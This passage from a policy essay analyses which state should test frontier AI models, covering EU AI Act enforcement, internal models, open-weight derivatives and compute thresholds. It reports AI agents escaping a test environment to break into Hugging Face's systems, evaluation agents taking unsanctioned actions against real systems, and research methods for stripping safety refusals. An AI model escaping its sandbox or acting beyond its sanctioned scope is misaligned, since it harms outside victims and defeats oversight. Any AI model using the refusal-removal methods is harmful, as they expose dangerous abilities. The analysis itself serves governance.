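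The higher tier partly solves the problem that a market rule applies too late. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that the model will reach it. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP spread evenly over 100 days would reach that threshold after two days, so the Commission should hear about the model during its first weeks of training. But the duty applies to models intended for the EU market. A developer that hasn't decided where to sell the model, or whether to sell it at all, can argue that it doesn't have to notify the Commission yet.

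A developer can also keep a model out of the EU on purpose. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that a developer whose model goes into another company's product keeps its duties unless it has explicitly excluded distribution in the EU. If it has excluded the EU, the duties would presumably pass to the company that brings the model there, which may know little about how the developer trained it.

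### From paper to enforcement

The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for another year. Just before that year ended, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028. It didn't change the paragraph of Article 2 on foreign developers, so the market rule for models still applies.

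Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, even if it sells little in Europe. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

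The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman warned that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) writes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that publicly raising a recall in connection with specific incidents is new for the Commission. The Commission wouldn't say which versions of the models were available in the EU, so outsiders couldn't easily tell which ones its market powers covered.

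These are early steps, and the unit that evaluates models had only 36 people as enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A recall would also work much better on a model running on the developer's own servers than on one that people have already downloaded.

### A say for states without labs

Most countries have neither frontier developers nor large clusters of chips, so under a territorial or nationality rule they would have no development to count and no developers to question. A market rule would appeal to them because it would let them set conditions for the models their people use.

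Few have done so. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the laws, guidance and strategies of 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no frontier developer. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of the four areas studied: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibited practices and incident reporting. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and only the EU legally required model developers to evaluate their models. Most other duties fell on local companies that use AI, which governments already regulated for other reasons.

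One explanation is market size. A developer can skip a small country more easily than the EU, whose 27 members act as one market. The policy writer Anton Leicht, whom Schwab and colleagues discuss, doubts that even the EU has enough leverage. He argues that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile, that the US government treats control over American AI development as a strategic necessity, and that technology rules no longer escape political attention. On this view, states without labs should concentrate on how people use AI.

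Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) make a similar recommendation in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, based on what the technology can do. Because one model can both tell children's stories and screen job applicants, they think rules for particular uses will track harm better than rules for the model. This argument is persuasive for hiring or lending, but less so for a model that can help attack computer networks. That ability arises in training and every product built on the model can inherit it, so a state that regulates only uses would have to catch each attacker separately.

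### Do developers change the model or leave the market?

Some people hope that one large market's rules will improve AI everywhere. European data protection law had this effect to some extent, because companies rebuilt their data systems for Europe and had little reason to keep a weaker version elsewhere. Christoph, cited by Schwab and colleagues, expects AI rules to have less of this effect, because a developer can cheaply sell the same model everywhere and supply the full documentation only in Europe. Iradukunda, also cited there, replies that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance, apply to the model itself. Making a separate model for each market would be expensive, so developers that sign the Code would follow it worldwide.

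Both could be right about different duties. A developer can limit extra paperwork to Europe, but training a model to refuse help with weapons also changes the copies sold in Brazil. A safety test falls in between, because its results help other states only if those states can see them.

The clearest evidence of developers responding to European rules comes from delayed and withheld products:

- In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. It restored the service about a month later, after adding privacy information, an age check and a way for Europeans to object to the use of their data in training.
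- Google opened its Bard chatbot to most of the world in May 2023 but to the EU only in July, after questions from the Irish data protection regulator.
- In 2024 Meta withheld the license for its image-reading Llama 3.2 models from companies based in the EU and individuals living there, although Europeans could still use other companies' products built on them.

So market access influences developers, but the first two cases were about privacy, and none of the three involved a canceled training run. The cases are stronger evidence for market rules that require testing and disclosure than for market rules that limit development. If a developer withdraws a model from a strict market, the people there are either protected from it or deprived of its benefits, depending on the model, but the model still exists.

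Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice, but the Act's duties still apply to it. Anthropic signed, and Mondaq's *New era of compliance in the EU* connects this with the company's handling of Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 Anthropic kept this model from general release because of its hacking ability and gave it to selected organizations to secure their software. EU guidance on systemic risk suggests similar precautions, including gradual release and access limited to vetted users. This is weak evidence of European influence, because Anthropic had its own stated reason to be careful and the Commission couldn't enforce the duties until August.

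### A model that nobody can buy

Whether Mythos Preview counts for a state also depends on the version of the market rule. Under the offer version, it counted only for states where Anthropic had given an organization access. Suppose an American software company in the program used it to find and repair a flaw, and a hospital in state C then installed the repair. The model would count for C under the output version but not under the offer version. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, for general use. Under the offer version, many states would have had no model of this class to count until then, about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had kept Mythos for its own staff, it might never have counted for any state.

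Developers often use a model internally before they release it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, as Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*. AI researchers commonly believe that these internal models are often the most capable at any given time, and developers can use them to help build their successors. They may be the models that a pledge on frontier development most needs to cover.

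The question became urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, as quoted in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in.

Pistillo sets out the arguments on whether the AI Act covers such a model. The Act's wording suggests that it does not. The Act covers an AI system once the developer puts it into service, which includes the developer's own use in the EU, but for general-purpose models, Article 2 mentions only placing on the market. Article 2 also excludes research and testing before release, and models that developers make and use solely for scientific research.

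The main argument for including internal use is that a developer's staff rarely use a bare model. The model needs other software to write files or run programs, and together they make up a system. If people in the EU use that system, the developer has arguably put it into service there. Recital 97, in the preamble to the EU AI Act, adds that when a developer builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service, the model should also count as placed on the market.

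The same recital exempts a model used for purely internal processes only if the model is not essential to a product or service for others, its use does not affect people's rights, and it does not pose systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). A model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP is at 50 times the threshold above which the Act presumes systemic risk, so it would normally fail the last condition.

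The argument is good, but it isn't a safe basis for a pledge. A recital helps courts interpret a law but can't create a duty by itself, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter. The Commission's guidelines don't help much either. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, found no significant explanation of how the duties apply during development.

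Even the broad reading needs some connection with the EU, such as engineers in a Paris office who use the model or receive its output. A developer could prevent that connection by restricting access to staff in California, and a state where the developer has no offices would have no such connection anyway. California's SB 53 avoids this problem by requiring large frontier developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use, whether or not they sell the model.

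Regulators also have trouble finding out about internal models, because these aren't on the market. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. The Commission has since opened a whistleblower channel, which may be its best source on models that are never released to customers.

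### Harm beyond the market

The break-in was also an example of harm during development. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had got out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Schwab and colleagues report similar trouble at Britain's AI Security Institute, which recorded 19 events in which agents took unsanctioned actions against real systems and people during ten evaluation runs. A victim's state may have no duty or claim under the offer version, because the developer hasn't offered the model to anyone yet. The AI Act does require developers to manage risks during development, but only for models that it covers.

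Theft creates a similar gap, because a thief who copies an unreleased model and runs it in secret doesn't offer it to anyone. The EU's security duty reduces this risk for models on its market, but if the developer had no plans to sell the model, no market state could have required better protection before the theft. A market rule modeled on the AI Act would also miss systems made exclusively for military or national security use, which the Act excludes.

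Harm can also start from a lawful sale. Suppose a developer offers a model in state C but not in D, and a criminal in C uses it to shut down a hospital in D. Under the market rule, the model is attributed to C, which had a duty to test it but may care less about D's hospitals than about its own. D can try to prosecute the criminal afterwards, but it had no right under the rule to demand a test beforehand.

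D might have banned the model because it was dangerous. Under the offer version, the ban would end D's claim to test results and incident reports, even though people in D could still be harmed by the model's use abroad. A pledge could let a state that bans a model for safety reasons keep receiving both, but the developer would have little reason to send them once it had no sales there to lose.

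## Who answers for a model fine-tuned from another country's open weights?

A developer can stop offering its model in a country, but it can't take back weights that people have already downloaded. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can retrain it and release the result, perhaps from another country and under another name. The new model usually gets most of its abilities from the original developer's work, while the modifier decides what to change. A pledge to test frontier models therefore has to specify whether the original developer's state or the modifier's state tests the new model.

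### Fine-tuning, merging and distillation

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as legal documents or examples of good code. It can change every parameter. A cheaper and very common method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small addition to them:

*W′ = W + UV*

Here W is one of the model's tables of parameters, and U and V are two much smaller tables. If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it holds about 67 million numbers. If U has 16 columns and V has 16 rows, together they hold about 262,000, or 0.4% as many. The modifier can publish U and V on their own as an "adapter", which is useless without the original model.

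Merging combines the parameters of two or more compatible models, for instance by averaging them. It needs no new data and almost no computing.

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It copies none of the teacher's parameters, so a developer can distill a closed model through its ordinary paid interface, as the White House accused Moonshot of doing for Kimi K3.

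The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models treat the three methods differently when a developer adds up a model's total training compute.

| Method | What it takes from the original | Does the original's training compute count toward the new model? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | All or nearly all of the parameters | Yes |
| Merging | Parameters from every parent | Yes, for every parent |
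| Distillation | Answers, but no parameters | No, only the computing that produced the answers, if they aren't public |

A student's compute total can therefore greatly understate the compute behind its abilities. Suppose a developer spends 3 × 10^24 FLOP on training a student and 10^23 on producing private answers from a teacher that took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. The student's total is 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP, even if much of its ability comes from the teacher. A pledge would normally treat a distilled model as new and attribute it to the student's developer, because it contains no part of the teacher.

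### How many models have a foreign base?

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models and their derivatives on Hugging Face. In February 2026, 70% of new derivatives were built on Chinese base models, up from 10% in November 2023. European models accounted for 4%, which leaves about 26% for American ones. Alibaba's Qwen models alone accounted for 69%, though Alibaba released a new Qwen series that month. The report assigned each base model to the country where its developer is headquartered, so its figures already follow a nationality rule.

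The cumulative total of derivatives is split more evenly between Chinese and American base models. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's August 2026 count of 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models and 82,506 of Google's. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), Qwen's total was 2.6 times Meta's, which implies about 58,000 for Meta. Google and Meta together had roughly 141,000, nearly as many as Qwen.

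These counts depend heavily on what qualifies as a derivative. According to Fortune (2026), Alibaba counts more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives, about twice Hugging Face's figure. Users had also made 28,531 conversions of Qwen models into GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers. Lambert and Brand left out these conversions, which involve no training.

None of these figures measures how many derivatives cross a border, because they also count domestic ones, such as a Chinese student's fine-tune of Qwen. Many of those who modify models also have no known location. Hugging Face's spring review (2026) found that individuals and scattered groups without a clear geographic base had made the models behind about half of all downloads.

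Companies do build on foreign bases, and their origins are easier to trace. Most American releases above 100 billion parameters in the first eight months of 2026 were built on Chinese models, according to The AI Wire. Cursor's Composer 2, the American coding model mentioned earlier, started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Lee Robinson of Cursor said in March 2026 that about a quarter of the compute used for the finished model came from the base and the rest from Cursor's own training. In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on about 300 topics censored in China.

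### Four candidate rules

Suppose a developer in state B publishes a model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, about the figure Scher and colleagues give for DeepSeek-R1. A company in state E then fine-tunes it with another 10^23 FLOP, 2.5% of the original compute, and publishes the result.

| Rule | Who tests the derivative | In its favor | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer's state | B | The developer knows how it trained the base | B may not know that the derivative exists |
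| Modifier's state | E | E can question the modifier and stop the release | E may have thousands of modifiers and no information about the base |
| Both states | B and E | One can catch what the other misses | Each may leave the work to the other |
| Modifier's state above a threshold | B for small changes, E for large ones | Hobbyists have no duties | Small changes can be dangerous, or can add up |

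The choice is difficult because, as Wang and colleagues point out, someone can fine-tune a model without knowing how its developer built it, and the developer may not know who will fine-tune it or why. A regulator in E could ask the modifier about its new training data but not about dangerous material in the original data. A regulator in B would have the opposite problem.

Making both states responsible for every derivative would be unmanageable. People published 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026, so China would have to test about 200 models a day from that family alone. Most models are also little used, and 85.6% of those on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. A threshold is therefore necessary, and the European Union already has one.

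### The European one-third guideline

The EU's AI Act puts its duties on a model's "provider", usually the company that develops the model and offers it on the EU market, but it doesn't specify when a company that modifies a model becomes a provider. Under the European Commission's guidelines, this happens when the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. One indicator is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. This test determines which company has the duties, and a pledge could then assign them to that company's state.

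For the base in the example, the one-third threshold is about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 13 times what the company in E used. If Robinson's figure is right, Cursor used three times as much compute on Composer 2 as was used for the base, which is nine times the threshold.

The threshold is a fraction because training on a given amount of data takes more compute for a larger model. A fixed number of FLOP would cover people who make modest changes to large models but not people who thoroughly retrain small ones. The Commission concedes that few modifications may reach one third now and describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking.

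According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), responsibility for a modified model below the threshold implicitly stays with the original provider, unless the modifier sells the model under its own name or trademark. That exception could be very wide, since companies usually give their products their own names.

The duties also depend on the base model. A modifier above the threshold normally has to document only its own changes and data, but if the base was classed as a systemic risk, the modifier takes on the full set of duties for such models. A base of 4 × 10^24 FLOP is below the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. If its developer releases it without charge under a free and open license, the developer doesn't have to draw up technical documentation or appoint a representative in the EU. Neither the developer in B nor the modifier in E would then have a duty under these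 rules to test the derivative for dangerous abilities.

#### Ten small steps

Now suppose that companies in ten countries each fine-tune the previous company's model with 10^23 FLOP.

*10 × 10^23 = 10^24 FLOP, or 25% of the original 4 × 10^24*

The ten companies do not come near one third, individually or combined. The guidelines have no rule for adding up the work of successive modifiers. If they did, a fourteenth company would bring the total to 35% and become responsible for the model, even though it had contributed no more than each of the others.

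A chain of modifications can also take a model past the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP without anyone clearly becoming responsible for it. If the base model had used 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, ten such steps would bring the total to 1.05 × 10^25. The original developer would have stayed below the threshold, and each modifier would have added only about 1%.

If a modifier doesn't know how much compute the original model took and can't estimate it, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10^25 FLOP when the base is classed as a systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP when it isn't. For the base in the example, the threshold falls from 1.3 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, so the company in E would exceed it with the same model. This gives modifiers a reason to choose bases with published compute figures, but whether a modifier knows the figure is a strange basis for deciding which country should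 test a model.

### A fixed limit on post-training

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues instead prohibits any post-training run above 10^23 FLOP. This rule is aimed mainly at models from before the agreement, many of which exceed the draft's general limit of 10^24 FLOP and already have public weights. The drafters reason that governments can't feasibly stop people from using those weights but can prevent large modifications.

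| | European guideline | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| What happens above the threshold | The modifier gains duties | The run is illegal |
| Threshold for a base of 4 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^24 | 10^23 |
| Threshold for a base of 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.7 × 10^26 | 10^23 |
| Ten steps of 10^23 FLOP each | No modifier gains duties | Each is legal if approved |

Each of the ten companies would be exactly at the treaty's limit. But runs above 10^22 FLOP need approval, so states would have to report all ten runs in advance to one international body, which could add up their compute. This reporting requirement may be more useful for a pledge than the limit itself, because it would reveal the whole chain whichever countries the companies were in.

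Limits on post-training are harder to enforce than limits on large training runs. The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Under the draft's assumptions, a cluster of that size would need two years for a run of 10^24 FLOP, but only about 73 days for 10^23 FLOP, the most that it permits for modifying a model. Someone could therefore reach that limit on undeclared chips and exceed it soon afterwards.

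### A small change can remove safeguards

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but undoing that training takes very little compute. In 2023 Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training with ten harmful examples, using OpenAI's own fine-tuning service and spending less than 20 cents. In 2024 Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found that refusal in each of 13 open-weight chat models depended largely on a single direction in the model's internal activity. They stopped most refusals by editing the parameters to suppress that direction, which required no fine-tuning and so would add nothing to the total measured against a compute threshold.

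Perplexity's model is a commercial example of a large change in behavior for little compute. The company used about 40,000 prompts. Assuming 2,000 tokens for each prompt and its answer, and counting the 37 billion parameters that DeepSeek-R1 uses at a time, the retraining took roughly:

*6 × 37 billion × 80 million ≈ 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP*

That is about 0.0004% of the original compute. Perplexity used it to remove censorship, but someone else could use the same amount to remove refusals to help with a cyberattack. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* makes the same criticism of the one-third guideline, which may miss changes that alter a model's behavior and risks without much compute.

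The criticism is right about safeguards, but compute is still useful for attribution. Removing refusals exposes abilities that the original developer had already trained into the model. Adding a substantially new ability usually takes more training, which compute measures at least roughly, although distillation weakens the connection between compute and ability. The one-third guideline is therefore a reasonable test of who created a model's abilities, but it works poorly for identifying who made them available to criminals.

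A pledge could add a second trigger, requiring anyone who deliberately removes safeguards from a frontier model and publishes the result to report it, however much compute they used. Such a rule would also cover useful work. After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the company's staff tried to analyze the attackers' code with closed frontier models, but the models' safeguards blocked the request. The staff finished the job by running a compressed version of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own computers. Defenders sometimes need a model that refuses less, so the trigger should probably lead to a report rather than a ban. The rule would also depend on honesty, since someone who strips safeguards to commit a crime won't report it.

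### When is a state legally responsible?

If somebody uses a derivative to attack a hospital in state D, D may want to hold B or E legally responsible as well as the attacker.

Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, private conduct generally counts as a state's own only if the state instructed, directed or controlled it, or later adopted it. Courts have applied the control test strictly. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels in Nicaragua. It did not attribute the rebels' abuses to the United States, because the evidence didn't show that American officials had effective control of the operations in question. By that standard, state B's subsidies, cheap chips or public praise for a lab wouldn't make the lab's release of weights an act of B. An order to publish a particular model probably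 would, although B would be responsible only if the release also broke an obligation it owed to D.

Under the articles, a state is also responsible for helping another state commit a wrong if the helper knows the circumstances and the act would have been unlawful for it too. According to the Commission's commentary, the helper must also intend its help to make the wrong easier to commit. B's government could be responsible if it tuned a model for attacking hospitals and gave it to E's army, knowing of the army's plan. When a private company publishes weights for anyone to use, the state isn't giving this kind of help, and B's government wouldn't normally know what E's army intended to do with them.

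Due diligence covers more cases, because it concerns the state's own failure to act. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, British warships had struck mines in Albania's waters. The court held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and had failed to warn the ships, though the court didn't find that Albania had laid them. A state may not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts that violate another state's rights. The duty requires reasonable effort, so a state can fulfill it even if the harm happens.

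| Case | Is the private conduct the state's own? | Could the state have failed in due diligence? |
|---|---|---|
| A company in B publishes weights on its own initiative | No | Arguably, if B knew of a serious danger and could have prevented the release |
| A company in E removes the safeguards, and criminals elsewhere use the result | No | Arguably, on the same conditions |
| A group in E uses the modified model to attack D | Only if E directs or controls the attack | Yes, if E knew and could reasonably have stopped it |

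The last case is the closest to Corfu Channel, because the attack comes from E's territory. The claim against B is weaker because publishing weights is normally legal, the harm depends on what a stranger later chooses to do, and B may have known only that misuse was possible. Governments also disagree about whether due diligence is binding in cyberspace or a voluntary norm. In 2001 the International Law Commission adopted separate articles on preventing cross-border harm from hazardous activities, but these cover harm through "physical consequences", so they apply more easily to a chemical leak than to published weights.

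General law therefore can't replace a pledge. If B and E made binding promises to test certain models and didn't test them, D could complain without having to prove that either government controlled a company or knew of an attack.

### Before and after release

The best reason to give the main duty to the original developer's state is that release can't be undone. Before publication, B can require tests, delay the release or insist that the developer serve the model only from its own servers. Afterwards, the developer can publish a safer version, but it can't make anyone use it. B also has to deal with only one developer, whereas there may be thousands of anonymous modifiers.

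Since removing refusals is so cheap, B's testers should then test the model both as published and after removing its refusals themselves, to measure what it can do without them. This is far easier than testing every later derivative, and E and everyone else can learn from the results what they are likely to face.

Supporters of open models object that this blames developers for other people's decisions. Knives and programming languages can also be misused, and researchers, small companies and security defenders benefit from weights they can inspect and change. The European Commission accepts part of this argument. It reasons that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how a modification will change the systemic risk if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The argument is much weaker when someone removes a model's refusals, because any developer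 can foresee that.

A more practical objection is that modifiers can switch to a base model from another state. Meta's share of new derivatives fell from 44% in August 2024 to 11% in February 2026, while Qwen's rose to 69%. Lambert and Brand attribute the shift to the models on offer, not to regulation, but it shows how quickly modifiers can switch. If B delays a release while an equally capable model is already available from a state with no pledge, the delay may achieve little. Delay matters most when B's model would be the first open one with some dangerous ability.

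The argument for holding the modifier's state, E, responsible is that E can inspect the company that modifies the model and B can't. That company may add training data on viruses, connect the model to laboratory equipment or sell it to customers unknown to the developer in B. Publishing the modified model can't be undone either, so E, like B, would have to act before release.

B should therefore answer for the abilities that its developer publishes, including those that appear once the refusals are removed. E should answer for substantial abilities that its modifier adds and safeguards that its modifier deliberately removes. To make this work for a chain of ten companies, each modifier above a low compute threshold, such as 10^22 FLOP, could publish the name of its base model and a running total of the compute added since the original release. Hugging Face already has a label for the base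 model, which Lambert and Brand used to trace the derivatives, but the label depends on people filling it in honestly.

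## What is counted twice, and what is not counted, when states choose different rules?

A fine-tuned model can go untested because each of two states expects the other to test it. The same can happen to a model built from scratch if states write their own pledges and each picks its own attribution rule. In the earlier example, a company from state B trains a frontier model in state A and sells it in state C. If all three states pledge to test frontier models and each chooses the territorial, nationality or market rule, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible combinations of rules.

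### Counting the combinations

Each state's pledge covers the model under only one of the three rules. A has the chips but neither the company nor the customers, so its pledge covers the model only if A chose the territorial rule. B's pledge covers it only under the nationality rule, and C's only under the market rule.

- **No pledge** covers the model if all three states miss it: 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations.
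- **One pledge** covers it if one state's choice fits and the other two miss. There are three ways to pick the state that fits: 3 × 2 × 2 = 12.
- **Two pledges** cover it if only one state misses. There are three ways to pick that state, and it has two choices: 3 × 2 = 6.
- **Three pledges** cover it in 1 combination, where A chose territory, B nationality and C the market.

If all three states choose the same rule, exactly one pledge covers the model: A's, B's or C's, depending on the rule.

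The eight gaps can arise even when every state acts in good faith. State A might count by nationality because it wants to monitor its own start-ups, State B by territory because it can inspect buildings at home, and State C by nationality because its neighbors do. Each rule is reasonable on its own, but under this combination nobody tests the model.

Across all 27 combinations, the average is exactly one pledge per model, the same as when all states choose the same rule. Mixed rules spread coverage unevenly but don't reduce the average. Coverage is worse during training, because C's pledge doesn't apply until the company offers the model there. At that stage, 12 of the 27 combinations leave the training run uncovered.

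The numbers change with more states. The table treats every combination as equally likely, which real governments' choices won't be, and rounds the percentages.

| Situation | No pledge | One | Two | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One host, one home, one market | 30% | 44% | 22% | 4% |
| Two hosts, each counting the whole run | 20% | 40% | 30% | 11% |
| One host, one home, ten markets | 1% | 5% | 13% | 82% |
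| One host, one home, model never offered | 44% | 44% | 11% | 0% |

In the last three rows, using the same rule no longer guarantees that exactly one pledge covers the run. Two hosts that both use the territorial rule cover it twice, and ten market states cover it ten times under the market rule. If every state uses the market rule, a model used only inside the company falls under no pledge. A second host helps prevent gaps only if it counts the whole run. If each host counts only its own part and both parts are below the threshold, the share of gaps rises from 20% to 44%.

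A developer that trains and sells at home is much easier to cover, because its state is host, home and market at once and the pledge applies whichever rule that state picks. Gaps are more common when states can stay outside the agreement. If A, B and C can each also choose to make no pledge, 27 of the 64 combinations leave a gap.

### How the Paris Agreement handles a cut with two claimants

Climate negotiators had to solve a similar problem for emission cuts that one country pays for in another. Article 6 of the UNFCCC's Paris Agreement lets states trade such cuts, and a corresponding adjustment prevents two states from claiming the same cut. Climate Focus' *Article 6 Corresponding Adjustments* explains that the state transferring a cut has to "un-count" it. Under the UNFCCC's *Guidance on cooperative approaches referred to in Article 6, paragraph 2* (2021), the seller adds the traded amount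 to its emissions and the buyer subtracts the amount it uses.

Suppose state P emits 100 million tonnes a year and state Q emits 60 million. Q pays for a cleaner factory in P, which cuts P's emissions by 5 million.

| Million tonnes a year | P | Q | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual emissions after the cut | 95 | 60 | 155 |
| If both states claim the cut | 95 | 55 | 150 |
| With corresponding adjustments | 100 | 55 | 155 |

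Without P's adjustment, the two accounts would show 5 million tonnes less than the factories emit. The adjustment changes only the figure that P compares with its pledge, not P's inventory. The seller adjusts its account for the year in which the cut happened, and the buyer must use the cut within the same pledge period.

States now use this system on a fairly large scale, but the bookkeeping has problems. Climate Focus' *Carbon Markets 2026 H1* (2026) counts 112 bilateral agreements and 28 million traded units by the end of June 2026. The UNFCCC's *Implementation of the guidance on cooperative approaches referred to in Article 6* (2025) reports that the first five completed reviews found inconsistencies, including in how states described their method for making the adjustments. The secretariat also lacked the money to finish the central reporting platform. Carbon Pulse's *Pitfalls in Article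 6.2 reporting* (2026) reports that every review up to June 2026 had found inconsistencies.

Carbon Market Watch's *A tick the box exercise?* (2026) objects that reviewers can recommend corrections but can't impose penalties or judge whether the reported information is credible. States may also delay their first report until their next two-yearly climate report. Switzerland and Ghana completed a trade in cookstove credits in July 2025, and nine months later information about it was still only on a Swiss website. Carbon Pulse's *Article 6 observers alarmed as missing BTRs delay corresponding adjustment* (2026) notes that dozens of governments were late with their two-yearly reports.

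The arithmetic of corresponding adjustments is therefore sound, but it depends on both states reporting the same trade on time. A late entry can still correct a carbon account, but it cannot make up for a test that an AI model should have had before release.

### What an AI adjustment would change

An AI equivalent would move training runs between national totals. Suppose A and B each promise to cap their yearly training compute. A's companies use 4 × 10^26 FLOP in A, and B's companies use 3 × 10^26 FLOP in B. The company in the example, also from B, uses another 2 × 10^26 FLOP on rented chips in A. The true total is 9 × 10^26 FLOP.

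| Rules (figures in 10^26 FLOP) | A counts | B counts | Sum | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both territorial | 6 | 3 | 9 | None |
| Both nationality | 4 | 5 | 9 | None |
| A territorial, B nationality | 6 | 5 | 11 | 2 too many |
| A nationality, B territorial | 4 | 3 | 7 | 2 too few |

One state should subtract the rented run in the third row, and one should add it in the fourth. The states would have to agree beforehand on which of them makes each change, because their incentives are the reverse of those in carbon trading. The buyer and seller of an emission cut both want to claim it, but a state near its cap would want a training run counted against another state, so both would offer to subtract the run and neither would offer to add it.

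A and B may never notice that both counted the same run, or that neither counted it, whereas P and Q at least know about their trade because they signed an agreement.

The market rule is unsuitable for such totals. If ten market states each counted the company's 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the run would appear in the world total as 2 × 10^27 FLOP. Market states could report the models on offer instead, but adding those numbers could count some models twice. If one state tests 30 models, another tests 25, and 10 are the same, together they have tested 45 models, not 55.

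Adjustments should apply only to runs that took place. States might also want credit for canceling a run, as they get credit for an emission cut, but this would require a baseline for what would have happened otherwise. Carbon traders have to estimate what a factory would have emitted without the project, and under the UN guidance they should set this baseline conservatively. For AI, the baseline would rest on little more than a company's statement of its plans. A developer could announce a run of 10^27 FLOP that it never meant to carry out, then cancel it so that its government had a credit to sell.

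### Why a second test can be useful

A cap limits a total, so counting a training run twice makes the total wrong. If A and B both require a model to be tested before release, the model is tested twice, but this causes no counting error unless someone counts each test as a separate model.

States need separate records for promises about yearly compute totals and promises about testing, even when both concern the same run. Suppose A subtracts the rented run from its yearly total because B has agreed to count it. If A's inspectors also stopped counting the run, an accounting change would have canceled a safety duty. A should leave the run's FLOP out of its total but still apply its testing threshold to the whole run.

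A second test helps more the more independent it is of the first. If each state's tests would catch a certain dangerous ability 80% of the time, one state alone would miss it 20% of the time, and two states testing independently would both miss it 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If both use the same questions and method, they will tend to miss the same things, and the second test will add much less.

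Overlap can make testing worse. If each state tests less carefully because the other is also testing, and each then catches the ability only half the time, together they miss it 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5), which is more often than one careful state would. The remedy is to name one state that must finish the full test by a given date, and let the others add to that test or step in if that state fails.

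Repeated testing isn't very expensive for a frontier developer. If a full test costs $2 million, three cost $6 million, compared with perhaps $140 million in chip rent for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Delay is a bigger problem. Three six-week tests take 18 weeks if run one after another, or six if run at the same time. Repeated testing can also increase the risk of theft, since each testing body with a copy of the model's parameters is another place they could be stolen from.

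Conflicting orders are probably rarer than companies fear, since a developer can often obey both governments, for instance by observing the longer of two delays. The conflicts that remain are mostly about information. If the model finds a flaw in widely used software, B might order the company to keep it secret until engineers have fixed it, while C's law requires a full incident report within days. The company can't obey both unless C accepts a report that omits the dangerous details.

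American states have already found ways to reduce the work of complying with overlapping rules. New York and California require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, so a developer can presumably write each document once. New York can also approve federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reporting, as the law firm Davis Polk explains. These arrangements work between governments that share courts and a constitution. Rival countries would find it harder to accept each other's tests, but they could still agree on a common form.

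### What a register of training runs would record

States can't correct a gap or an overlap that they don't know about. A common register could give every large run a number before it starts, as the UN system gives unique identifiers to traded emission cuts. Each run's record would need six entries besides its start and end dates.

| Entry | What it shows | Who could check it | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
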